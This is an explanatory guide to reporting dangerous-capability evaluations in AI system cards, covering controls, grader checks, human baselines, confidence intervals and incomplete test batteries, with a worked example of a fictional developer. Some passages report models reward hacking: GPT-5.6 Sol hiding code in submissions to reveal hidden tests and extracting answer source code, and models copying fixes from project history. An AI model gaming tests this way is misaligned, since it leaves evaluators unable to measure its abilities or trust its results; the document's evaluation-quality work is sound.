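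### Answers the model has already seen

A task that nobody could solve from the information given is an accidental negative control. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not mention. While solving it, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting, which it seems to have learned in training.

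OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to try to get information about it from three models, one each made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's ID. OpenAI ran the same check on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

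This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores, because a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. A developer can estimate this effect better by comparing scores on old questions with scores on equally difficult ones written after the model's training data ended.

A model can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history of code changes. This is easier to fix than memorized answers, because the developer can delete the history and rerun the test but can't easily make a model forget.

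"We checked for contamination" is too vague for a card. Harrow should say whether its quiz questions have ever been public, how it looked for memorised answers, and how many it found. A low score on a contaminated test is still informative, since a model that does badly after seeing some of the answers is probably weak, but a high score is much less informative.

### Checking the graders

Multiple-choice answers are simple to mark, but a human or automated grader has to judge a written laboratory protocol. STREAM has separate criteria for each type of grader.

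| | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders: who | Qualifications and any institution they belong to | Also how many, how the developer recruited them, and any training |
| Human graders: how | What the instructions covered, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking | Also how many people graded each answer and how they settled disagreements |
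| Human graders: agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a reason for having none |
| Automated grader: what | The underlying model | Any fine-tuning or other changes |
| Automated grader: how | The marking guide and how the grader applied it | Also an example prompt, and whether the grader marked each answer more than once |
| Automated grader: checks | Whether the developer compared it with experts, with another automated grader or with nothing | How well they agreed and on what share of the answers, or why the developer made no comparison |

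Cohen's kappa matters because simple percentages of agreement can mislead. It measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had passed answers at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The graders both failed only 5 answers and disagreed about 10, so they can hardly be said to agree on what a wrong answer is.

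Disagreements between graders can also disappear from the results. In McCaslin and colleagues' example of a good answer, three graders discuss each response they scored differently. If they still can't agree, which happens for 7% of responses, the developer excludes the question from the analysis. The excluded questions might be poor ones, or the responses might be the unusual solutions that matter most in a test of dangerous capability. The developer should say what the excluded cases had in common.

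Automated graders have their own weaknesses, such as favouring answers from models in the same family. The joint exercise led partly by UK AISI compared two automated graders with human graders in nine languages. The automated graders disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. The dataset was small, and the graders were judging whether an AI agent had behaved safely, which is harder to define than whether a protocol is correct, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that an automated grader works.

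STREAM accepts a correlation as evidence that an automated grader agrees with experts. In its example, three microbiologists re-mark 192 of 1,920 answers, and their marks correlate at about 0.8 with the grader's. But a rank correlation shows only whether the grader and the experts put the answers in a similar order. A grader that marks every answer 10 points too low could have a perfect rank correlation with the experts and still put a dangerous model's score below the threshold. A more useful card would also report how many correct answers the grader rejected, which affects the detection rate, and how many wrong ones it accepted, which affects the false-positive rate.

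### Human baselines

A control helps show whether a test works as intended, and a baseline provides a result to compare with the model's score. The same people can provide both if they are given the same tools, instructions and scoring as the model, but they seldom are.

At minimum, STREAM requires a developer reporting a human baseline to state the number of people, their qualifications, their score, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited and motivated them, how long they actually spent, how uncertain their score is, and how their test differed from the model's. Motivation matters because bored experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, 15 experts earn $200 an hour and a bonus of up to $200 for high scores.

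Harrow's draft card says only that "security students broke into 18 of the 40 computers". A fuller version needs a few more sentences:

> Nine final-year students from one university worked as a team for two weeks and broke into 18 of the 40 computers. A lecturer who advises Harrow recruited them. We paid them $30 an hour, with no bonus for success. They had internet access but no AI tools, and used their own laptops instead of our harness. They had no time limit on any one computer, whereas the model had four hours.

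Readers can now see that the comparison favors the students in one way and the model in another. The students had more time, which raised their score, but little reason to persist with the hardest computers. They are also more skilled than the untrained extortionist in Harrow's threat model, so an AI model that does worse than they did could still help him a great deal.

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a missing baseline can matter. It compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of people, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, but not whether any of them was good. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added published scores from human experts, which made the modest improvement look like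 expert-level performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error.

The comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test favors Gemini, because the experts had to find every correct answer to each question while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this, as developers should when they borrow a baseline. They found that Gemini matched or beat experts on written tests, most of them multiple choice, which does not show that it could replace an expert in a laboratory.

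A human baseline can also be too low to help qualify a test. For example, the experts averaged a low score on the virology quiz in Anthropic's September card, so their results can't confirm that the answer key is right on the many questions they got wrong.

### Earlier models and other reference points

Comparing a model with its predecessors can reveal a sudden jump in capability, but the result depends heavily on the version of the test. OpenAI's card for o3 reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers ran a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden the improvement because both models were already close to the highest score it could register.

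Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a large cumulative gain. If each release scores 4 points above the last, a developer can truthfully describe five releases in a row as only slightly more capable than the one before, even though the score has risen by 20 points. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect. A developer can guard against it by always including one fixed reference point, such as a human score or the first model it tested.

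Some developers have good reasons for not using a human baseline. Recruiting people may be illegal or dangerous, or models may already be so far ahead that the comparison no longer helps. Under STREAM, the developer must explain the reason and offer another way to interpret the score. A company whose model is well behind the leaders can compare it with a stronger model. Others can ask a panel of experts to agree beforehand on which scores would worry them. In the standard's example, eight biosecurity specialists agree that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. The panel's thresholds are opinions, so the card should state the main doubts about them.

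For misuse, the most useful comparison is often with an attacker who has no model, because it comes much closer than a comparison with earlier models to showing whether the model adds to the danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares multiple-choice scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but the company's red-teaming experts judged the model's answers against what someone could find on the web. The company also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which novices worked either with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet.

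### When a control goes wrong

An unexpected control result doesn't make the whole test worthless. What a developer can still conclude depends on which control went wrong.

| | The model's failures | The model's successes | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control fails | Say nothing about the model | May be genuine, once someone has read the transcripts | Affected tasks as untested, the cause if known, and the scores before and after any repair |
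| Negative control succeeds | Still suggest weakness, since the test was easier than intended | Doubtful until someone finds the leak | How the control succeeded, which tasks it affected, and the score without them |

Suppose Harrow runs its script in June and the harness crashes on the same 14 computers. Harrow should repair the harness, run the script again to confirm that it works on all 40, and then test the model on the 14. The card should give both results and explain the order of events. It should not count the 14 crashes as failures by the model, or omit them because better data has replaced them. If there is no time to repair the harness, Harrow can report the other 26 results and treat the 14 computers as a coverage gap.

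Running the controls before the model also removes most of the temptation to look for faults only after an alarming score.

### When nobody can pass the test

Some tests have no capable solver to use as a positive control. Nobody can responsibly build a new biological weapon to check that a test would recognise one, and perhaps no person or model can finish the hardest hacking tasks. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. Readers most need to know whether anyone has solved the challenges when a model scores zero, because broken challenges would also give zero.

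A developer can still run a partial control. Harrow's engineers could plant a flaw in a program, so that they know an attack exists and can write it. They could also divide a long attack into stages and find a solver for each, though this wouldn't show that anyone could complete all the stages in a row.

Another option is to help the model until it succeeds. Harrow might first tell it which program contains the flaw, then what the flaw is, and finally give it the working attack to run. If the model fails even when given the attack, the problem is probably in the environment, the scoring or the way the model uses its tools. If it succeeds once it knows where the flaw is, the later stages work and it had failed because it couldn't find the flaw. This doesn't require a solver better than Harrow's own model.

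None of these methods gives a detection rate for the full task, so a failure on it shouldn't rule the capability out. A success can still count, if someone has checked that it was genuine. Harrow's card could state this in a few sentences:

> No person or model has completed this test. Our engineers completed each of its five stages separately, and our scoring software accepted all five solutions and rejected five deliberately broken ones. Harrow-2 completed two stages. We do not know how often a fully capable model would complete the test, so we did not use this result to conclude that Harrow-2 is below our threshold.

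## Reporting scores and their uncertainty

Harrow's draft card reports the quiz in one line: "Harrow-2 scored 71% on our 200-question security test." Even if the answer key is sound, a reader can't tell whether 71% came from a single run or the best of twenty, whether the model attempted every question, or how much the score would change if Harrow ran the quiz again.

### What belongs next to a score

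STREAM covers most of this in four criteria.

| | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | How many different questions or tasks the model attempted | If the developer used only part of a test, the size of the whole test and how it chose the part |
| Format and scoring | The form the answers took | Any scoring detail that could change the result, and any departure from the test designer's method, with the reason |
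| Summary of results | The statistics that best represent performance, usually the mean and the best result | The reason for choosing them, with the figures in text, a table or a labelled graph |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level (such as 95%), or a similar measure | The number of runs, with the interval in text, a table or a labelled graph |

McCaslin and colleagues ask for the best result as well as the mean because a single dangerous answer can do serious harm. In their invented example, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. The best result means little without the number of runs, since the best of 50 runs will usually beat the best of 5 from the same model.

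The standard does not require a developer to say which source of variation its interval covers. Across ten runs, the invented model's scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and the 95% interval is 42.1–52.5%. Each end of the interval is 5.2 points from the mean, which is twice the standard error across runs (8.2 ÷ √10). The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs of the same 48 questions, but a reader could easily assume that it also covers how the model would do on 48 different ones.

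System cards have often omitted confidence intervals. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all took some version of the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, but Reed and colleagues found labelled confidence intervals for it only in Google's card.

### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) addresses this ambiguity by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions similar to those in the set. An interval for benchmark accuracy has to cover only the randomness in the model's answers, while one for generalized accuracy must also cover the randomness in which questions the designers happened to write.

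Suppose Harrow-2 always gets 110 of the 200 quiz questions right, always gets 26 wrong, and gets the other 64 right half the time. Its average score is 142, or 71%. Rerunning the quiz can change the results only on those 64 questions, but a new set of 200 questions might contain more or fewer that the model always gets wrong.

With *n* questions and *K* runs, the two standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: √(*W* ÷ *nK*)
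- generalized accuracy: √((*B* + *W* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

*W* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, here 0.08. *B* is the variance between questions in how often the model gets them right, here about 0.126. Multiplying each standard error by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval.

| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 questions | ±3.9 points | ±1.2 points |
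| Similar questions in general | ±6.3 points | ±5.1 points |

Ten runs shrink the first margin by more than two-thirds but the second by only a fifth. Harrow would have to write more questions to shrink the second much further.

Most evaluators divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the publication, that method gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Harrow might therefore have good evidence that Harrow-2 beats Harrow-1 on this quiz, but much weaker evidence that Harrow-2 knows more about security.

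Keller and colleagues also tried a regression called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. They tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that the regression often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, though it relies on more assumptions about the data. The regression can also show differences that are hidden in an average. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of reasoning problems about tables and a set about formal logic. Their answers to each question were more consistent from run to run on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more from question to question.

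"Similar questions" is still a narrow class. Neither interval accounts for the difference between answering questions about security and attacking a hospital, and extra runs won't change that. NIST makes the same complaint about benchmarks in general, that developers claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy on mathematics problems.

Harrow should also decide in advance how to compare an interval with a threshold. If 75% on the quiz were its rule-out score, 71% would fall below it, but the interval would extend above it. To rule a capability out, the upper end of the interval should be below the threshold. With all this in mind, Harrow could replace its one line with a short paragraph:

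> The helpful-only version of Harrow-2 answered 142 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly (71%, 95% confidence interval 65–77%). We used every question, ran the quiz once and counted refusals as wrong answers. We calculated the interval by treating our questions as a sample of the similar questions we could have written. It does not include uncertainty from using other prompts or from the difference between a quiz and a real attack.

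### No successes, and many attempts

Suppose a model attempts an attack 20 times and fails every time. Its measured success rate is 0%, but its true chance of success could be well above that. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is 13.9%. A model with a higher chance of success would fail all 20 attempts less than 5% of the time, so 13.9% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A developer would need 299 attempts, all failures, to bring the bound below 1%.

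Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). At 13.9% per attempt, it is 53%. So even after 20 straight failures, Harrow couldn't rule out that an attacker with five attempts would succeed more often than not.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its attempts overall, the independence formula would give it a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts at a task. But more attempts don't help on tasks where it always fails,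 so the real figure can't be much above two-thirds.

A card should say whether "20 attempts" means 20 attempts at one task or one attempt at each of 20 tasks. The first gives good evidence about that task and very little about others. The card should also say whether the attempts shared a harness or a prompt, because a single fault in either could have made all 20 fail.

Publishing results for each task helps for the same reason. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models, with five runs per task. It points out that two models can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. A network defender can plan around the first pattern much more easily. The comment also warns that a single run can greatly overestimate or underestimate a model's performance.

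Even ten runs can leave a lot of doubt about a success rate. AISI gave two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts each at The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack 3 times and the later one 6 times. A card could truthfully report that the success rate had doubled, but the 95% Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples, overlap. They are about 11–60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31–83% for the later one.

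Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are the same, so it is better to examine the difference directly. If the checkpoints were equally good and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint. Stopping at ten is understandable, since each attempt can use tens of millions of tokens.

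The earlier checkpoint's three successes show that it can complete the attack. The intervals matter for claims about how often a model succeeds or how much it has improved.

### How the format and scoring change the message

On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and o1 both scored 59%, but when they had to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two formats set different tasks, so o3's lower score doesn't mean that it got worse. The format may not explain the whole drop either, because Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The test's designers published their recommended format only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. The card does explain clearly how OpenAI changed another biology test from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

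According to McCaslin and colleagues, some test designers have found it harder for models to select every correct answer than to write a free response, where good writing can make up for limited knowledge. Readers therefore can't correct for a test's format by assuming that open-ended questions are always hardest.

Partial credit can change a score just as much, and it can change which of two models scores higher. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models operate a desktop computer, and its results can be reported as full-completion or partial-credit scores. Suppose a test has ten tasks of five steps each. One model finishes three tasks and makes no progress on the rest, so it scores 30% under either rule. Another completes four steps of every task but finishes none, so it scores 80% with partial credit and 0% for full completion.

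A full-completion score is closer to what an unattended model can deliver, while a partial-credit score may give earlier warning that a model will soon be able to finish the task. A card must not compare one model's partial-credit score with another's full-completion score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows evaluators to vary prompts between models to bring out each one's best performance, but says the scoring should always be the same.

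### Three time horizons for one model

METR summarises how well a model does software tasks with a figure called the 50% time horizon. It gives the model about 230 tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person ten hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for ten hours, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

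In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
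|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three treatments have problems. Counting cheating as failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, though none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

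METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A card that cites METR should give the same reasons. If it prints only "11.3 hours (95% interval 5–40)", readers will assume that the true value almost certainly lies in that range, even though a different scoring rule moves the estimate far outside it.

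Confidence intervals generally leave out the analyst's own choices. In March, METR (2026) examined how much such choices affected its results, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example. Its published intervals cover which tasks happened to be in the test, and often extend to half and double the estimate. They don't cover the following:

- **Public tasks.** Excluding tasks that are publicly available cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on a few long research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
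- **The shape of the curve.** Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A better record produced a worse result because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks.
- **Task lengths.** Errors in the estimates of human time may have inflated the leading models' horizons by enough that correcting them would cut the figures by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. For tasks of eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of 31.

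METR found that most reasonable alternatives stayed within its very wide intervals, but people who quote the figures tend to leave out the intervals. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors had already complained that many people overstate the method's precision.

A system card could include a similar list for its most important test, though it wouldn't need as much statistical detail as METR's. Harrow could report its practice-computer score both counting crashed runs as failures and excluding them, and explain which result it used and why.

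### "No significant difference" and "no effect"

In a randomised trial published in 2026, novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Some could use language models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. A separate analysis pooled results from the individual tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

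The two results point in opposite directions, but so few people in either group finished the series that one or two more successes would have changed the comparison a lot. Although the pooled analysis used more of the data, its interval still runs from a 26% reduction in success to a more than 2.5-fold increase.

"No significant difference" correctly describes the completion rates. It means that chance could easily explain the gap. The trial doesn't support the much stronger claim that language models had no effect. It also doesn't support the claim that models make novices 40% more successful, because the interval includes no change.

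Before claiming that a model gives no important help, a developer should decide how much help would be important. If Harrow would worry about a doubling of success, an interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't rule that out. If it would worry only about a tripling, the same interval is fairly good evidence against one, at least for those tasks and models. Deciding before the trial also lets the developer work out how many volunteers to recruit. A trial too small to detect a doubling will probably find "no significant difference" even if the model does double success, so a developer could get a reassuring headline by recruiting fewer people.

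The card should give the estimate and the interval next to the conclusion. One sentence is enough, such as "We found no significant difference, but our results are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling."

### Correcting a published score

Some errors are found only after publication. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The penalty had inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak models, so it also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

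The correction matters even though the new figure for Opus 4.6 is well within METR's wide uncertainty interval. Random error can push different models' scores in different directions, but this mistake pushed the leading models' scores the same way.

METR's tracker records the correction in one dated line, while a separate March post explains the cause and how much the scores changed. Someone who reads only the tracker learns that an older figure is out of date but not how much it changed. A system card should give the old score, the new score and the reason for the change in one place.

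Sometimes the test changes. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, released a second version after finding errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems and now has 43. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable, even though both are percentages on "FrontierMath Tier 4". If a developer tests its new model on the corrected problems and copies the previous model's score from an old card, the apparent gain includes the effect of the corrections. The developer should retest the old model or, if it kept that model's answers, regrade those for problems that have not changed. If it can do neither, it should leave out the comparison.

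The same applies when an evaluator extends a test. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Sol's three figures come from the older set, Time Horizon 1.1, and a card that quotes any of them should name that set.

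If Harrow later found mistakes in its quiz, its correction might read:

> We corrected these scores on 14 July because our answer key was wrong on 5 of the 200 quiz questions. After we marked the same answers again, Harrow-2's score rose from 142 to 145 and Harrow-1's fell from 121 to 120. The gap between the models is therefore 25 questions, not 21. We use this quiz for exploration only, so the correction does not change our conclusion about the cyberattack threshold.

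## Describing incomplete or unqualified batteries

Harrow had a quiz score it could correct, but it has no score for the volunteer trial it dropped and a poor one for the practice computers, where its harness kept crashing. If a developer leaves tests like these out of its card, readers will assume that everything it planned went well. A developer that includes them has to decide what conclusions each test can still support.

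### A status for every test

The simplest remedy is to list every planned test and every part of the threat model that has no test, and give each a status. In the table below, "at its ceiling" means the model scored close to the highest result the test can register, so the test can't show how much better the model might be.

| Status | What the card must disclose | Conclusion allowed | Conclusion not allowed |
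|---|---|---|---|
| Not planned | Which part of the threat model has no test, and why | The developer did not assess this part | The risk from this part is low |
| Planned but not run | What the test was for, why it did not run, and which results the developer had seen when it dropped the test | The question is still open | Other tests answer the question, unless the plan said so beforehand |
| Partly run | How many items the model attempted out of how many, how the developer chose them, and why it stopped | A score for the attempted items, and a range for the whole test | A single score for the whole test, unless the attempted items were a random sample |
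| Invalid | The fault, the items it affected, and the score before anyone found it | The test did not measure the capability, though a success may count if someone has checked it | The model lacks the capability |
| Run without controls | Which controls are missing | The model got this score, and a checked success shows that it can do that task | A low score rules the capability out |
| At its ceiling | The score, the highest score the test can register, and earlier models' scores | The model is at least this capable | The model is no more capable than this, or no better than an earlier model with the same score |
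| Valid | The controls, the uncertainty, and the score ranges set in advance | Whatever the developer said beforehand that such a score would show | Anything about parts of the threat model that the test does not cover |

A test can have more than one status, and then all the limits apply.

When a developer drops a test before running it, the date of that decision matters as much as the reason. "We ran short of time" is believable if Harrow cancels a trial before it has any results, but readers should also know if it cancelled the trial the day after a worrying pilot. METR makes a similar disclosure on its time horizon tracker, where it has listed three recent models without results (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) and warns readers not to treat the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. Without that warning, readers might assume that a missing model is weak.

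The reporting template by McCaslin and colleagues includes a fill-in sentence for tests that the developer only partly ran. The developer states whether the model attempted every item and, if not, how many items were in the subset and how it chose them. Suppose Harrow stops a 50-task test after 30 tasks, of which the model has solved 12. The model solved 40% of the tasks it attempted, but its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. If Harrow picked the 30 tasks at random, 40% is a fair estimate for all 50. If it started with the quickest tasks, as people short of time tend to do, the remaining 20 are probably harder and 40% is too high.

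A test can also finish without producing a usable score, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks. METR (2026) believes that the prompts in the evaluation scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. A developer whose test fails this way should therefore publish the relevant prompts along with the cheating rate, since different prompts might have given a valid result.

The highest possible score on a test may be well below 100% if some of its questions are broken. The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging a benchmark by whether it still separates models of different ability, regardless of how high the scores are. When a benchmark no longer does this, developers usually write a harder version or look for new tasks. Until they have a replacement, the card can report the old score only as a lower limit on the model's ability.

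### Twelve planned tests

A year after Harrow-2, Harrow tests Harrow-3 against the same threat model, an untrained extortionist who wants to lock a hospital's records. Harrow plans twelve tests covering five steps of the attack and sets a rule-out score for each. Harrow says the model "passes" a test if it scores at or below the rule-out score, so a pass is evidence of lower risk.

Harrow runs nine of the tests. Two of these, both on backups, fail a positive control. A script that should delete the mock hospital's backups gets an error message instead, because the server is misconfigured. Harrow-3 passes six of the other seven.

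| Step of the attack | Planned | Run | Valid | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in through a software flaw | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Talking staff out of a password | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Moving through the network | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Disabling backups and locking records | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Coaching an untrained person | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** | **7** | **6** |

Somebody at Harrow writes "86% passed" in the summary because Harrow-3 passed 6 out of 7 tests. The arithmetic is right, but the figure leaves out five of the twelve tests. The pass rate for all twelve would have been 50% if Harrow-3 had failed those five and 92% if it had passed them, so 86% is near the top of the possible range.

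The range isn't a confidence interval, and Harrow can't narrow it by assuming that the missing tests would have gone like the others. Developers tend to run out of time for slow tests that involve people, which are often the most realistic, and Harrow-3 might have done quite differently on them.

Skipping the control would have raised the reported pass rate. The faulty server would have blocked the model as well as the script, so Harrow would have counted both backup tests as passes, even though they measured nothing, and reported 8 out of 9, or 89%.

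Even if the 92% figure were accurate, it wouldn't show whether Harrow-3 has reached the threshold. A percentage treats the tests as interchangeable, but the threshold concerns guiding someone through a whole attack, and the steps of an attack depend on each other. If an extortionist can get in with a stolen password, three reassuring results on software flaws provide much less reassurance.

The backups are different because a hospital that still has them can restore its records and refuse to pay. If valid tests had shown that Harrow-3 can't help with the backups, Harrow would have had a good argument that the attack fails there, even with gaps in its testing of other steps. It would still have needed to check that the extortionist couldn't buy a ready-made tool for that step. Harrow therefore probably lost its most useful evidence because of the misconfigured server.

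The card must name both steps that have no valid test, because "Five tests did not produce results" would also be true if every step had lost one test and kept another. Harrow should also replace the percentage with three counts: six tests gave a reassuring result, one gave a worrying result, and five gave no result.

If a system card reports the share of planned tests that were completed, a developer could plan only the tests it expects to finish and then report that it completed all of them. The card should therefore list each step of the threat model alongside its tests, so that readers can see which steps had no planned test as well as which had tests that broke.

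Harrow's draft has none of this:

> Harrow-3 passed 86% of the tests in our comprehensive cyberattack evaluation. We found no evidence that it could help an untrained person attack a hospital, and it remains below our threshold.

"Comprehensive" describes a battery with valid results for three steps out of five. "No evidence" ignores the one test that did give some evidence, and relies on silence from five tests that couldn't have given any. "Remains below" is a finding that Harrow hasn't made. A better paragraph is about five times as long:

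> We do not know whether Harrow-3 has reached our cyberattack threshold, so we are releasing it with the safeguards that the threshold requires. We planned twelve tests and have valid results from seven. On six, Harrow-3 scored low enough to meet the standard we had set in advance for lacking the skill. On the seventh, it took control of 11 of 30 computers in a simulated network, above our limit of 6. We have no valid test of two steps in the attack: talking staff out of a password, and disabling backups and locking records. We did not run the password tests because their ethics review was late. Both backup tests failed a control because our server rejected an attack that should have worked. We also cancelled a trial with untrained volunteers because we recruited too few. We made these decisions before seeing any results. We will repeat the backup tests by 1 March and publish the scores.

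The paragraph opens with the unanswered question because the battery was meant to answer it. A reader who stops after the first sentence will still know the main point.

### A gap in METR's tasks

Harrow's gaps came from a late review and a badly configured server. A battery can also develop a gap without anyone making a mistake, because models become too capable for its tests to measure.

To measure a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. METR therefore gave Claude Mythos Preview's result as "at least 16 hours". The same month, it added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

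Five tasks are very few for this purpose. If a model solved all five, and they were a random sample of long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would solve all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A perfect record would therefore only just show that the model's horizon was longer than those tasks, and wouldn't show how much longer.

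METR had noticed the problem months earlier. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) said that even the enlarged set had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do, and that METR was working to raise the ceiling. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) added that most of the tasks behind the original horizon had taken people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the models it discussed, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that the results also came to depend more on the analysts' choices as models solved more of the tasks.

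A card that cites the Mythos Preview result must keep the words "at least". Without them, "a time horizon of 16 hours" presents the limit of the test as a measurement of the model. "Can do a two-day job" overstates the result, because a time horizon refers to a 50% chance of success on tasks like METR's. If next year's model also gets "at least 16 hours" on the same tasks, its developer can't cite the two results as evidence that progress has stopped. An adequate sentence would be: "Mythos Preview's time horizon on METR's software tasks is at least 16 hours, and there were too few longer tasks to say how much higher it is."

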